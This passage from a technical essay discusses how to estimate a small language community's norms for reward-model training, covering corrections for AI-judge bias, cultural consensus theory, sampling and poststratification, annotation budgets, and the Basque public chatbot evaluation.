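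Suppose that an AI judge compares 20,000 pairs of formal and familiar answers and picks the formal one 75% of the time. The project's three speakers label 200 pairs each. On those 600 pairs, the speakers pick the formal answer 57% of the time and the AI judge 72%. Subtracting this 15-point difference from the judge's 75% gives a corrected estimate of 60%. This is three points higher than the speakers' labels alone would give, because the judge picks the formal answer less often on the 600 pairs than on the full 20,000. That difference suggests that the 600 pairs happened to be a little less favourable to formality.

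The correction removes the AI judge's average bias, however large, but it can add noise. If the judge and the speakers disagree on a share d of pairs, and their average labels differ by g, the variance of the difference between their labels is d − g². With 30% disagreement and a 15-point gap, the variance is 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the human labels alone, so the simple correction does slightly worse than ignoring the AI judge. A refined version, which multiplies the AI labels by a factor below 1, would cut the noise variance in this example by about 14% at best.

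The number of people sets a limit that neither version can remove. With N pairs labelled by the AI judge and n by J people, the variance is approximately

Var(estimate) = (variance of AI labels)/N + (variance of human − AI)/n + τ²/J

The AI judge's labels contain no information about how these J people differ from the rest of the community, so subtracting the labels doesn't remove those differences. In the running example with τ at 0.5, speakers' rates of choosing the formal answer have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The last column below is for a hypothetical perfect AI judge that removes all the noise except the differences between people.

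| Who labelled the 600 pairs | Standard error, human labels only | Standard error with a perfect AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 12.2 points | 12.0 points |
| 3 people | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |
| 10 people | 4.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 40 people | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |

AI labels therefore help most when a project already has many annotators. The method's usual formula does not account for who gave each label and would give a standard error of about 2 points in every row.

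A developer can build the same correction into reward-model training by first calculating the loss (the error that training minimises) with AI labels on all pairs. For the pairs that people labelled, the developer then adds the loss with human labels and subtracts the loss with AI labels. The correction has to be specific enough to catch errors that cancel out across topics. For example, an AI judge whose preferences are too formal for fishing and too casual for funerals could have an average error of zero.

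A developer who knew how large an AI judge's bias usually is could also give some weight to its uncorrected average. If the judge typically differs from a community's average by as much as a single speaker does, the best estimate counts it as one more speaker, so three speakers and the judge are as informative as four speakers. To learn the usual size of the bias, the developer would need to compare the judge with many speakers in several languages. The bias may also be larger than usual in a language the model handles poorly.

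### Testing whether an AI judge can replace an annotator

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, designed a test of whether an AI judge fits in with a group of annotators as well as another member would. It needs at least three human labels on every item, but it does not need to know who gave them. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw items at random from the labelled ones, allowing repeats.
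2. Draw three human labels for each item and calculate how well these panels of three agree.
3. Replace one label in each panel with the AI judge's label and calculate the agreement again.
4. Take the change in agreement and add an allowance equal to 10% of the human disagreement.

After 300 rounds, the AI judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of them. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and disagreement is 1 minus alpha. On MultiPref, the human panels have an alpha of 0.28 and so a disagreement of 0.72, which makes the allowance about 0.07. Panels that include the AI judge must therefore stay reliably above 0.21. Those with Gemini-3.1 Pro as the judge averaged 0.33.

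Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data with known right answers. It accepted 88% of the AI judges that were more accurate than the humans with 100 items, and 98% with 200 items. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges. They recommend at least 100 items, and more if there are only two possible labels or few annotators per item, both of which are usually true of a small language's preference data.

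On real data, the outcome depended heavily on the task. Across 20 datasets, 18 models passed in only 95 of 201 combinations, even with the best prompt for each model. On a dataset about loneliness, human panels had an alpha of 0.90, but adding any of the AI judges lowered it to 0.61 or less.

In a language with three available speakers, all three would have to label the same pairs, which means at least 300 labels for 100 pairs. Each round of the test would draw new items but use the same three people, so a pass would show only that the AI judge agrees well enough with them. The test cannot detect a mistake or a taste that the AI judge shares with them.

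Omar and colleagues advise against using the test if human agreement is below 0.2, and most of their own datasets of preferences between AI outputs fall below that level. The limit matters for the teacher, the nurse and the boatbuilder, whose alpha is −0.15 when they compare formal and familiar answers shown in random order. Given a few hundred of these pairs, an AI judge would pass whether it always picked the formal answer or always picked the familiar one. On pairs that differ only in grammatical correctness, their alpha is 0.32 and the test is informative. An AI judge would have to choose the correct answer more than about 68% of the time to pass.

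An AI judge can also pass the test overall but fit a minority poorly. In DICES, a dataset of conversations rated for safety, four AI judges passed with the whole pool of annotators. When the researchers repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one judge passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. Testing a group separately requires three labels per item from that group, so a project would need three speakers of the island variety to find out whether an AI judge suits them.

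### Consistency and imported norms

The case for AI judges is strongest in tasks with a right answer. Omar and colleagues had one such dataset, in which people identified objects in small photographs. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across all datasets, models that passed with the standard prompt usually raised the panel's agreement above that of the humans alone. For spelling or factual accuracy, an AI judge that knows the language well could be a better third annotator than the nurse.

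Higher agreement is less desirable when speakers really do differ. Omar and colleagues therefore propose a stricter version of their test, in which an AI judge also fails if it raises agreement too much. A judge that always prefers the polite "you" would be consistent, but its labels would hide the disagreement between the teacher and the boatbuilder.

Using the same AI judge for many languages could also give their reward models the same errors. If 50 small languages rely on a judge that is biased toward a certain tone, all 50 reward models will be pushed toward that tone. If each language relied on three speakers instead, the errors would differ between languages because each group has its own idiosyncrasies.

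## How can a small community's norms be estimated, and with what uncertainty?

A norm is a shared expectation in a language community about correct or fitting speech or conduct. Before a project can state its uncertainty about a norm, it has to decide whether it is estimating a single shared answer or the proportion of the community that holds a view. Suppose three speakers of a small language all answer that a letter to a stranger should use the polite "you". Their agreement is strong evidence of the accepted form if the language has only one for such letters and each speaker knows it fairly well. But if speakers differ over the matter, the three answers are only weak evidence of how many of them favour the polite form.

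### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists often ask people about local plants, illnesses or customs without knowing the correct answers themselves. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed cultural consensus theory, a method that estimates the answers and each informant's knowledge at the same time. It assumes that every question has one correct answer for the whole group, that informants answer independently, and that each informant's chance of knowing the answer is the same for every question.

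That likelihood is the informant's competence, D. Informants who don't know an answer guess among the L options, so

P(correct) = D + (1 − D)/L

With two options and a competence of 0.6, an informant is correct 80% of the time. Three such informants are all correct on 51.2% of questions and all wrong on 0.8%, so if both options were equally likely beforehand, the odds that a unanimous answer is correct are 64 to 1. The informants split two to one on the other 48% of questions, where the odds in favour of the majority are only 4 to 1.

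The researcher can estimate competence from how often informants agree. Two informants match if both know the answer, or if at least one guesses and happens to give the same answer as the other. Adding up these cases gives

P(i and j match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

With two options, this is the agreement equation from the Dawid–Skene model in another notation. Once the observed matches are corrected for guessing, each pair of people gives the product of their competences, DᵢDⱼ, and three people are again enough to work out everyone's competence.

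Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Competence estimated from matches between students' answers alone correlated at 0.93 with their actual scores. They then kept only four students, two strong and two weak, and the method still recovered 37 of the 40 answers.

Estimates from any three of those four students would have been much less reliable. One of the strong students had a score equivalent to a competence of 0.80, and the estimate from all four students was 0.90. Solving the equations for this student and two of the others gives 0.99, 0.48 or 0.42, depending on which two. In one of these sets, another student's estimated competence is 1.45, which is impossible for a probability. More questions would make the match rates more precise, but a project with three annotators would still depend on every assumption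 being right.

*Culture as Consensus* includes a table of how many informants a study needs. The figures below are for settling at least 95% of two-option questions.

| Average competence | Chance of a correct answer | Informants for 95% confidence | Informants for 99% confidence | Informants for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 6 | 9 | 10 |

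These numbers are small because the method makes strong assumptions. Like the Dawid–Skene model, it treats shared mistakes as knowledge. Most of the 41 students believed that an actor called Burton had played Spartacus, so the method classified this false statement as true. Agreement is also weaker evidence when informants share a source. Suppose the three informants learned 10% of their answers from the same schoolbook, which is right 80% of the time. When all three agree, the odds that they are right fall from 64 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

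The method also needs questions that have a culturally correct answer. Romney and colleagues require them to be "part of a shared belief system, not idiosyncratic preferences", and leave preference data to other kinds of models. "Which form would people here expect in a letter to a stranger?" therefore fits the theory better than "Which answer do you prefer?", because an annotator can be wrong about what people expect. The boatbuilder could correctly report that most readers expect the polite "you" and still dislike it.

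### Testing for a single culture

With enough informants, researchers can test the assumption that they all share one set of answers. If they do, a single factor, competence, explains the whole pattern of agreement apart from chance. Researchers check this by calculating the eigenvalues of the table of corrected matches, which measure how much of the pattern each successive factor explains. The first eigenvalue should be several times as large as the second, and no informant's competence should be negative.

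Data from a Guatemalan town show consensus on one question about disease but not on another. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicine, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values. Romney and colleagues concluded that these informants had no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies, although many writers had treated such beliefs as shared in Latin America.

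As with the Dawid–Skene model, data from three informants can barely test the assumption of a single set of correct answers, because three competences can reproduce the three match rates exactly. In the earlier example, half the preference pairs differ in grammar and half in formality. The teacher and the nurse agree on 58% of all pairs, the teacher and the boatbuilder on 54%, and the nurse and the boatbuilder on 51%. A single set of correct answers fits these rates exactly, with competences of 0.8 for the teacher, 0.2 for the nurse and 0.1 for the boatbuilder.

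To infer the answers, the method weights each person's vote by ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)], which is 2.20 for the teacher, 0.41 for the nurse and 0.20 for the boatbuilder. The teacher therefore outvotes the other two combined on every pair, so the community's estimated norms are the teacher's answers.

A second island speaker with the boatbuilder's preferences would expose the problem, because the two would agree on 75% of pairs, while two people with competences of 0.1 should agree on only 50.5%. Three people can also fail the test if some of them agree less often than chance. On the formality pairs alone, for example, the boatbuilder's competence would be −0.6. But with only three informants, passing the test is hardly evidence of a single culture.

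Even with more people, passing the test is limited evidence of a single culture. Researchers commonly require the first eigenvalue to be at least three times the second. Oravecz, Vandekerckhove and Batchelder warn in *Bayesian Cultural Consensus Theory* that a lower ratio suggests more than one culture, but a higher ratio cannot prove there is only one. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), a language model played a panel of four local characters for each of 20 countries, and the characters answered 310 moral dilemmas. Every panel passed, with a median ratio of about 23, but because the same model played all four characters, their agreement is no evidence that real people in those countries agree.

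### Bayesian and multi-culture models

The original method gives one number for each person's competence, with no margin of error. Oravecz and colleagues use Bayesian inference to get a range of plausible values instead. For one of the Guatemalan informants, the estimated competence is 0.93, and the probability that it is below 0.7 is less than 1%. Their software also allows for differences in how hard questions are and how people guess, for example by saying "true" when unsure. Oravecz, Anders and Batchelder extended the approach to use information about the people and the questions, which could include an annotator's dialect.

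In *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can tell culture-specific norms from universal ones, three annotators voted on whether the label already supplied for each norm was right. They were unanimous on 97.44% of the 3,323 norms that passed a two-thirds vote, and on all 68 from the Pacific Islands. If some annotators accept the supplied label whenever they are unsure, their unanimity partly reflects that habit. Deliberately showing them some wrong labels would reveal how strong the habit is.

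Other extensions allow several cultures, each with its own set of correct answers. In the model that Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, describe, every informant belongs to one culture, and the correlation between two people's answers is a product of three terms:

corr(i, j) = corr(i, i's culture) × corr(j, j's culture) × corr(the two cultures)

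The last term may be small or negative, so two competent people can disagree without either being careless. The number of large eigenvalues suggests how many cultures there are. In a simulated example, Anders and colleagues used 45 informants, 15 from each of three cultures. Three annotators who disagree could come from one, two or three cultures, and three people are too few to determine the number with this model.

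These models treat every question separately, so they cannot predict the community's answer to a new one. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) represents each item by a list of numbers from a pretrained neural network. Its model learns how these numbers relate to each group's consensus and also infers the number of groups. It predicted opinions about items outside its training data in areas such as perceived risks and humour, and it worked with sparse answers. A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has judged, so this version of the theory comes closest to what a developer needs. But it can estimate a group's consensus only if members of that group have answered some questions.

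*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies the theory to language models, studying how well they match people's answers in settings with one culture and with several. It estimates the consensus as an average weighted by competence, so people who often depart from the majority count for less. This is sensible if they are mistaken, but it underrepresents a minority whose norms are different.

### The share of the community that holds a view

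Where speakers hold different views, the quantity to estimate is p, the share of the community that holds a given view. Suppose every value of p from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand (a uniform prior). If n randomly chosen speakers all hold the view, the probability that p is below x is x to the power n + 1. The table compares this probability with the odds for a shared answer when each speaker is right 80% of the time.

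| Speakers asked, all agreeing | 5% chance that the share is below | Chance that only a minority holds the view | Odds that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 25% | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 37% | 12.5% | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 47% | 6.3% | 64 to 1 |
| 5 | 61% | 1.6% | 1,024 to 1 |
| 10 | 76% | 0.05% | about a million to 1 |

If ten speakers all give the same answer, it is almost certainly widely shared, but up to a quarter of the community could still plausibly disagree. If only two out of three speakers agree, the 90% interval for the share of the community that holds their view runs from 25% to 90%.

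The prior matters when so few people answer. A common method that uses no prior takes as its lower bound the smallest share that would produce three agreeing speakers at least 5% of the time. That share is 37%, ten points lower than the bound in the table.

Evidence from similar questions can replace the uniform prior. The Guatemalan study reports how many people gave each answer for every disease, so we can calculate how often three of them, chosen at random, would agree, and how often they would agree on the minority answer. On contagion, the three would agree 75% of the time, and 0.7% of those agreements would be on the minority answer. On hot and cold medicine, they would agree 34% of the time, and 13% of those agreements would be on the minority answer.

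A project with three annotators and several hundred similar questions can use how often all three agree to judge how far to trust any one unanimous answer. Three people choosing at random between two options would all agree 25% of the time, so a rate close to that is a warning that unanimous answers may be due to chance. The project should calculate the rate separately for spelling, forms of address and other topics, since a high rate on one doesn't imply a high rate on the others.

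### Communities with only dozens of speakers

These calculations assume that the community is much larger than the sample. If a language has 12 speakers left, three of them are a quarter of the community. For a sample of n people from a community of N, the finite-population correction multiplies the standard error of an estimated share by

√[(N − n)/(N − 1)]

The correction lowers the standard error by 12% when the project asks 10 of 40 speakers, and to zero when it asks everyone. It also changes the floor in the earlier variance formula from τ²/J to (τ²/J)(1 − J/N).

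The table applies the same idea to unanimous answers, treating every possible number of supporters in the community as equally likely beforehand.

| Speakers in the community | If three out of three agree, at least this many hold the view | If ten out of ten agree, at least this many hold the view |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 (58%) | 11 (92%) |
| 20 | 10 (50%) | 17 (85%) |
| 50 | 24 (48%) | 40 (80%) |
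| Very many | 47% | 76% |

Each figure has a probability of at least 95%. The correction matters a lot when the project reaches most of the speakers, but very little when it reaches three out of 50.

It also applies only if the target is the language's current speakers. A community that is reviving its language may care more about what suits future learners, and interviewing all 12 current speakers does not remove the uncertainty about that. The 12 may also disagree. If they split seven to five and each is right 80% of the time, the odds that the majority is right are only 16 to 1.

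### Who volunteers

All the intervals so far assume random sampling, but projects usually work with people they can reach. These people may be younger, more urban or more bilingual than other speakers, or may all speak one dialect. Suppose that 40% of a community is under 35, and that 80% of this group wants a chat assistant to use the familiar "you", compared with 40% of older speakers. Overall, 56% of the community then wants the familiar form. If two-thirds of the volunteers are under 35, roughly as in Aya, the expected estimate is 67%.

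Rules meant to guarantee authenticity can narrow the pool of annotators further. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), which extracted everyday cultural knowledge from language models, recruited two annotators in each of five countries. Each had to be proficient in English, have lived in the country for at least ten years, and have two parents native to it. All ten had university degrees. *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025) asked two students from each country whether norms were representative of their culture. In some countries both students approved every norm, which left Cohen's kappa undefined. Students who agree completely may still share views that older generations would reject.

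Poststratification corrects for known imbalances in a sample by averaging the answers within each group and weighting each average by the group's share of the community. With ten younger volunteers and five older ones, this removes the 11-point bias in the example, but the standard error rises from 11 points to 14 because the five older people now count for more. The typical total error barely improves, from 15 points to 14.

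Poststratification needs reliable counts of speakers in each group, which few small languages have. It also needs at least one volunteer in every group. Three dialects, two age bands and two levels of schooling make 12 groups, and three annotators can cover at most three. The volunteers must also resemble the other members of their group. Age, region and education explained almost none of the differences in scoring habits among PRISM's participants, so weighting by such characteristics may not correct differences in taste.

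Multilevel regression and poststratification deals with thin groups by partially pooling their estimates before applying the population weights. Small-area estimation uses the same principle for places. In the standard model, which Fay and Herriot introduced in 1979, a regression predicts each area's average from facts such as its age structure, and the final estimate is

γ × (area's own average) + (1 − γ) × (regression's prediction),  where γ = A/(A + V)

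Here V is the sampling variance of the area's own average, and A is the variance of the true differences between areas that the regression does not explain. Suppose one of five islanders favours the polite "you", the regression predicts 55%, and areas typically differ from their predictions by 10 percentage points. Then γ is about 0.17 and the estimate for the island is 49%. If the island does have its own norm, this estimate misses most of the difference. Estimating A also requires data from many areas, so the method suits a language with a few respondents in each of 30 districts better than one with three annotators in total.

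### Dialect and the written standard

A written standard can serve as an answer key, but it may differ from what people say. *Irish-BLiMP* (McGiff, Tran and colleagues, 2025) is a test of Irish grammar made up of 1,020 sentence pairs, each with one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable one. Three fluent speakers wrote the pairs using grammar books and the official written standard, and at least two people reviewed each pair. The paper lists as a limitation that the judgements do not apply to dialect-specific features.

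Three native speakers then chose the better sentence in each pair. Their answers matched the key 90.1% of the time, and the paper gives their agreement rate as 77.27%. At that accuracy, two speakers must on average have agreed on at least 80% of the sentence pairs, so the 77% is probably the share on which all three agreed.

McGiff and colleagues take these results to confirm that the pairs are valid and unambiguous. But if all three speakers agreed on 77% of pairs, they disagreed on about 230 of them. Given both percentages, at least two of the three must also have rejected the standard's answer on between 25 and 71 pairs. Some of these rejections may be slips, or may reflect errors in the pairs themselves. Others may reflect ordinary usage that has moved away from the standard, or a dialect that never followed it. The accuracy score counts all of these rejections as human mistakes.

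If a developer judges correctness by the standard variety of the language, the reward model will give low scores to regional forms that native speakers consider normal, penalising the speakers who use them. To find such cases, the project would need to know which speaker chose which sentence, and to have more than one speaker of each dialect.

### How many people does a grammaticality judgement need?

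Linguists have long relied on very few speakers, often only themselves, to decide whether a sentence is acceptable. In *SNAP Judgments* (2016), Mahowald, Graff and colleagues tested 100 English contrasts randomly chosen from a leading journal and used the results as a prior for new ones. They recommend asking at least five people about at least five sentences of each type. If every judgment favours the expected version, a full experiment would probably find at least 75% agreement, and 93% on average.

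A uniform prior gives a more cautious answer. If five speakers all agree, the expected share is 86%, with a 5% chance that the true share is below 61%. The stronger claim in *SNAP Judgments* depends on the new contrast resembling those that English-speaking linguists have published.

In *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, Linzen and Oseki (2018) selected published contrasts in Hebrew and Japanese that they found doubtful and tested them on many speakers. About half failed to replicate. Because they picked doubtful cases, half is not the general error rate, but the result shows that some wrong judgements get published. They suggest that English judgements may be more reliable because more linguists can check them. A language with a handful of trained speakers has even fewer people to check its judgements than Hebrew or Japanese.

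Other grammar tests in the same family as *Irish-BLiMP* use very different numbers of people. McGiff and colleagues report that the Chinese test required at least two native speakers, while the Dutch one had at least 30 for each grammatical pattern. Two careful speakers may be enough to catch a badly built sentence, but 30 can also show that speakers disagree about a pattern.

### Measuring how divided people are

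Estimating how much speakers disagree takes more people than finding the majority view. Suppose speakers split evenly on one question and 90 to 10 on another. Three randomly chosen speakers will be unanimous 25% of the time on the first and 73% on the second, so a single unanimous result could come from either.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) measured how many labels a model needs to learn such differences. The data were 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 people's judgements of whether one sentence followed from the other. Kohli trained a model on the proportions of each label, using between 3 and 100 labels per pair. With about ten labels per pair, the model's predicted proportions were nearly as close to those in the full set as they would get. The model needed 20 to 50 to learn which pairs people disagree about.

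Adding the same amount of uncertainty to every label was a poor substitute for collecting many labels. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was at most 0.49, compared with 0.64 when the model learned from all 100 labels. Kohli expects the general pattern, but not the exact numbers, to hold elsewhere. Ten labels per pair can come from far more than ten people across a dataset, so these results do not show that ten annotators are enough to represent a community.

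Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied polarisation, in which opinions form separate clusters, and asked whether groups such as men and women explain it. Their measure compares the highest secondary peak in the ratings with the main peak. Suppose ten people rate a formal greeting from 1 to 5, and five give it a 1, one a 2, one a 4 and three a 5. The secondary peak, at 5, is two people higher than the rating next to it, and the main peak is five people high, so the polarisation is 2/5, or 0.4. The measure needs a graded scale, because a choice between two answers cannot produce two separate peaks.

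If gender explains a split in the ratings, ratings within each gender should be less polarised than ratings within random groups of the same sizes. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that this comparison needs no more than about 20 annotators per comment. In two datasets with five or six annotators per comment, some comments stayed polarised under every possible grouping. They suspect that too few of those annotators belonged to the group behind the split for it to be visible. One of the two was the large toxicity dataset described earlier, so a large pool of annotators does not help if only a few of them judge each item.

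Combining comments does not solve the problem either, because opposite disagreements can cancel out. If men find one comment offensive and women another, men's and women's pooled ratings look alike. In a small language, islanders might be more formal than mainlanders in letters but less formal in conversation, and averaging over letters and conversation would show no difference between the two groups.

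### Who may speak for a community?

People disagree about who should state a community's norms, and statistics can settle only part of the question. Random sampling gives every speaker an equal chance of being selected. It suits questions about what users want, such as how many prefer an assistant that uses the familiar "you". It works less well for knowledge that few people have, because most people in a random sample would be guessing.

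Recognised experts or elders may be worth consulting for such knowledge. Romney and colleagues describe a study of the Aguaruna people in which women identified varieties of manioc better than men did, and one in a Mexican town in which healers and older women agreed more about illness than other women did. Consensus analysis can identify experts from their answers, without relying on reputation. But it defines an expert as someone who agrees with the rest of the group, so an elder who remembers a form that everyone else has forgotten would get a low score.

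In deliberation, speakers discuss a question before they decide. They can hear why islanders avoid a word and agree on different forms for different settings. Discussion also makes their answers dependent on one another, so the odds of 64 to 1 no longer apply to a joint decision by three people. Recording each person's answer before the discussion preserves how far they differed.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's 2019 principles hold that Indigenous peoples should have authority over data about them, including how others use it. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) gives them the right to take part in decisions that affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures. By this standard, three fluent speakers picked by a developer can provide information about their community but cannot decide on its behalf.

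Recognised bodies can disagree too. New Zealand's Māori Language Commission recommends marking long vowels with a macron, as in "Māori", while the Waikato-Tainui tribes write the vowel twice, as in "Maaori". A survey could estimate how many writers use each spelling, and a consensus model might classify the less common one as an error. A developer could not determine from either result which spelling an assistant should use when it writes for Waikato-Tainui.

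## How should a limited annotation budget be spent?

Hiring a few annotators and giving each of them thousands of pairs saves recruitment and training costs but reduces accuracy. The variance formula for an average over people gives the size of the loss.

### The best number of labels per person

Suppose that recruiting one annotator costs a and each label costs b. If J people give m labels each, the project costs J(a + bm), so a budget of C pays for C/(a + bm) people. Substituting this for J in the earlier formula gives the variance of the estimated community average:

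Var = (τ² + σ²/m)(a + bm)/C = (aτ² + bσ² + bτ²m + aσ²/m)/C

Only two of the terms depend on m. The term bτ²m grows with m, because money that pays for more labels from the same people cannot pay for new people. The term aσ²/m shrinks, because the project gets more labels for each recruitment fee. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

m = √(aσ² / (bτ²))

Each annotator should therefore label more pairs if recruitment is expensive or single labels are noisy, and fewer if speakers differ widely. The budget C does not appear in the result, so a project with twice the money should hire twice as many people and ask each for the same number of labels.

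In the running example, τ² is 0.25 and σ² is 4. If recruiting a person costs as much as 100 labels (a = 100, b = 1), the best number of labels per person is √1,600, or 40. A budget of 6,000 then pays for about 43 people.

| People | Labels each | Total labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,900 | 5,700 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 5,500 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.098 |
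| 43 | 40 | 1,720 | 0.090 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.095 |

The plan in each row costs about 6,000. The most accurate plan produces less than a third as many labels as the plan with three people, but its standard error is less than a third as large.

A developer can plan without a precise value of τ, which a small pool of annotators cannot provide. If they assume that τ is 0.5 when it is really 1, they will collect 40 labels from each annotator instead of the optimal 20, but this raises the standard error only from 0.155 to 0.160.

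Often a project cannot find 43 speakers at any price. If it can find only five, spending the whole budget on them gives a standard error of 0.225. Asking them for 100 labels each costs 1,000 and gives 0.24, so spending the other 5,000 lowers the standard error by only 0.015. Adding a sixth speaker who also gave 100 labels would give 0.22, which is better than spending the whole budget on five. The sixth speaker would therefore be worth recruiting even for 4,900, or 49 times the usual fee.

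This calculation covers a single preference, but a reward model also has to learn about features such as spelling, tone and factual errors, some of which appear in few pairs. Suppose a certain grammatical mistake appears in 1% of pairs and all speakers dislike it equally. Only the number of labels matters when nobody disagrees, so the plan with three people, which yields 57 labels on the mistake, has a standard error of 0.26, while the plan with 43 people yields about 17 and has a standard error of 0.49. Hiring 30 people for 100 labels each is a reasonable compromise. It produces 74% more labels than the 43-person plan, which is the best for formality, and is nearly as accurate on formality.

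### Items against raters

A developer must also decide how many people should judge the same pair. With 43 people giving 40 labels each, a project could cover 1,720 pairs once or 40 pairs 43 times. If the preference for formality varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the standard error is 0.09 with 1,720 prompts and 0.12 with 40. Spreading people over different pairs is therefore better for learning an average preference.

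Most research on how to divide a budget between items and raters concerns test sets for comparing finished models. In *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (2023), Wein, Homan and colleagues built a simulator that estimates how confident a researcher can be that one system is better than another. Homan, Korn and colleagues extended the simulator to cover this division in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024). As in the rater-tracking study described earlier, a test has to detect which of two simulated models is slightly worse.

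Homan and colleagues found that the best way to split a budget between items and raters per item depended on how they compared models. When they measured how far each model's average rating for an item was from people's average, adding raters per item helped, in some cases up to 100 or more. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to find a significant difference on this measure. When they counted the items on which one model came closer than the other, adding items helped instead.

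In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to categorical ratings, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and between 1 and 500 raters per item. They fitted the simulator to real datasets, including two questions about job-related tweets. The table gives the smallest budget at which they detected the worse model when they mixed 30% noise into its answers, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

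| Dataset | Comparing majority votes | Comparing the full spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

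In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend using more items to measure agreement with the majority and more raters to measure the range of opinion. They add that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few and that researchers often need more than ten.

The recommendation to use more than ten raters is sound for measuring disagreement, but the best designs in the table are not realistic test sets. A thousand ratings with 120 per item cover only eight items, and the last design covers a single tweet. This works in a simulation that draws all items from one distribution, but eight prompts cannot cover the grammar, forms of address and topics that matter to a language's speakers. The best number of raters also depends on the statistic. For the full spread of ratings, one to eight raters per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals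 at the same budgets.

Other evidence favours rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) measured how consistently repeated studies rank the same systems. Rankings were consistently more stable when studies collected one rating for each of n documents than when they collected two for each of n/2 documents. For training data, Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lin, Mausam and Weld that also suggests collecting more items with one label each.

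These simulations also treat every rating as independent. Homan and colleagues note that this is valid if, for example, each person rates at most one item. When a language has few annotators, the same people rate everything, and Pandita and colleagues later found that tracking raters across items raises the number of ratings a test needs. Three speakers also cannot give ten people's opinions on a pair. A small project should therefore put most of its training labels on different pairs and save repeated judgements for a smaller set used to measure disagreement.

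### The Basque public evaluation

A project in a smaller language can recruit far more than 43 people. In 2025, researchers at the University of the Basque Country invited any Basque speaker to compare chatbots on a website. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1,680 people took part over 14 days and gave 12,890 preferences.

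Participants gave their education and proficiency in Basque, then wrote their own prompts and compared answers from two models, choosing one or declaring a tie. They judged content and language separately, and answered a third question about overall quality if the two judgements conflicted.

In the separate judgements, the team's largest model scored 1,127 for content, well below the 1,183 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. For language, it scored 1,083 and GPT-4o scored 1,093, a difference within the margin of error. From the overall scores alone, 1,141 and 1,188, the researchers could not have told whether their model needed better Basque or better answers. A reward-model developer could use such separate labels to train one score for language and another for content.

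The average participant gave fewer than eight preferences. By the formula above, that is the best number if recruiting someone costs about as much as four labels, which is plausible for a website with a short registration form. If participants were a random sample who contributed equally, the standard error in the running example would be about 0.02, compared with 0.22 if the same 12,890 labels came from five people.

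However, the participants were not a random sample, and most had a university degree. The organisers also gave prizes for activity, which brought in more people but attracted some who clicked through comparisons to win. The team banned these users after automatic checks and manual review. A prize draw with one ticket for anyone who completes 40 careful comparisons would reward participation without encouraging anyone to do thousands.

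Several conditions probably helped attract so many participants, though Sainz and colleagues did not test this. Participants needed little time and no particular level of Basque. The researchers worked at a local university with funding from the Basque government. Their models, trained on 4.3 million Basque documents, wrote usable Basque, and they had the computing power to run 19 of them at once.

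Basque has roughly 800,000 speakers, so about one in 500 took part. At the same rate, an event would attract about 20 people for a language with 10,000 speakers and two for a language with 1,000. Twenty people who gave eight labels each would produce only 160 labels, but their standard error for formality would be about 0.19, lower than the 0.225 from five people who gave 1,100 labels each. A public event could therefore help a language with 10,000 speakers, especially if organisers visited schools or community meetings instead of relying on a website. They would first need a model whose answers are good enough to compare.

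The Basque researchers ran the event to evaluate models and did not train on the preferences they collected. They released the data, so a later project could test whether a reward model trained on 1,680 people's choices generalises better to new speakers than one trained on the choices of a few.

### Shared pairs, repeated pairs and a reserved annotator

If every annotator labels different pairs, nobody can tell differences between annotators from differences between pairs. Suppose a teacher labels questions about school and a boatbuilder labels questions about fishing. If the teacher picks more formal answers, the teacher may prefer formal language, or formal language may suit school questions better. Giving both annotators some of the same pairs makes it possible to tell these explanations apart.

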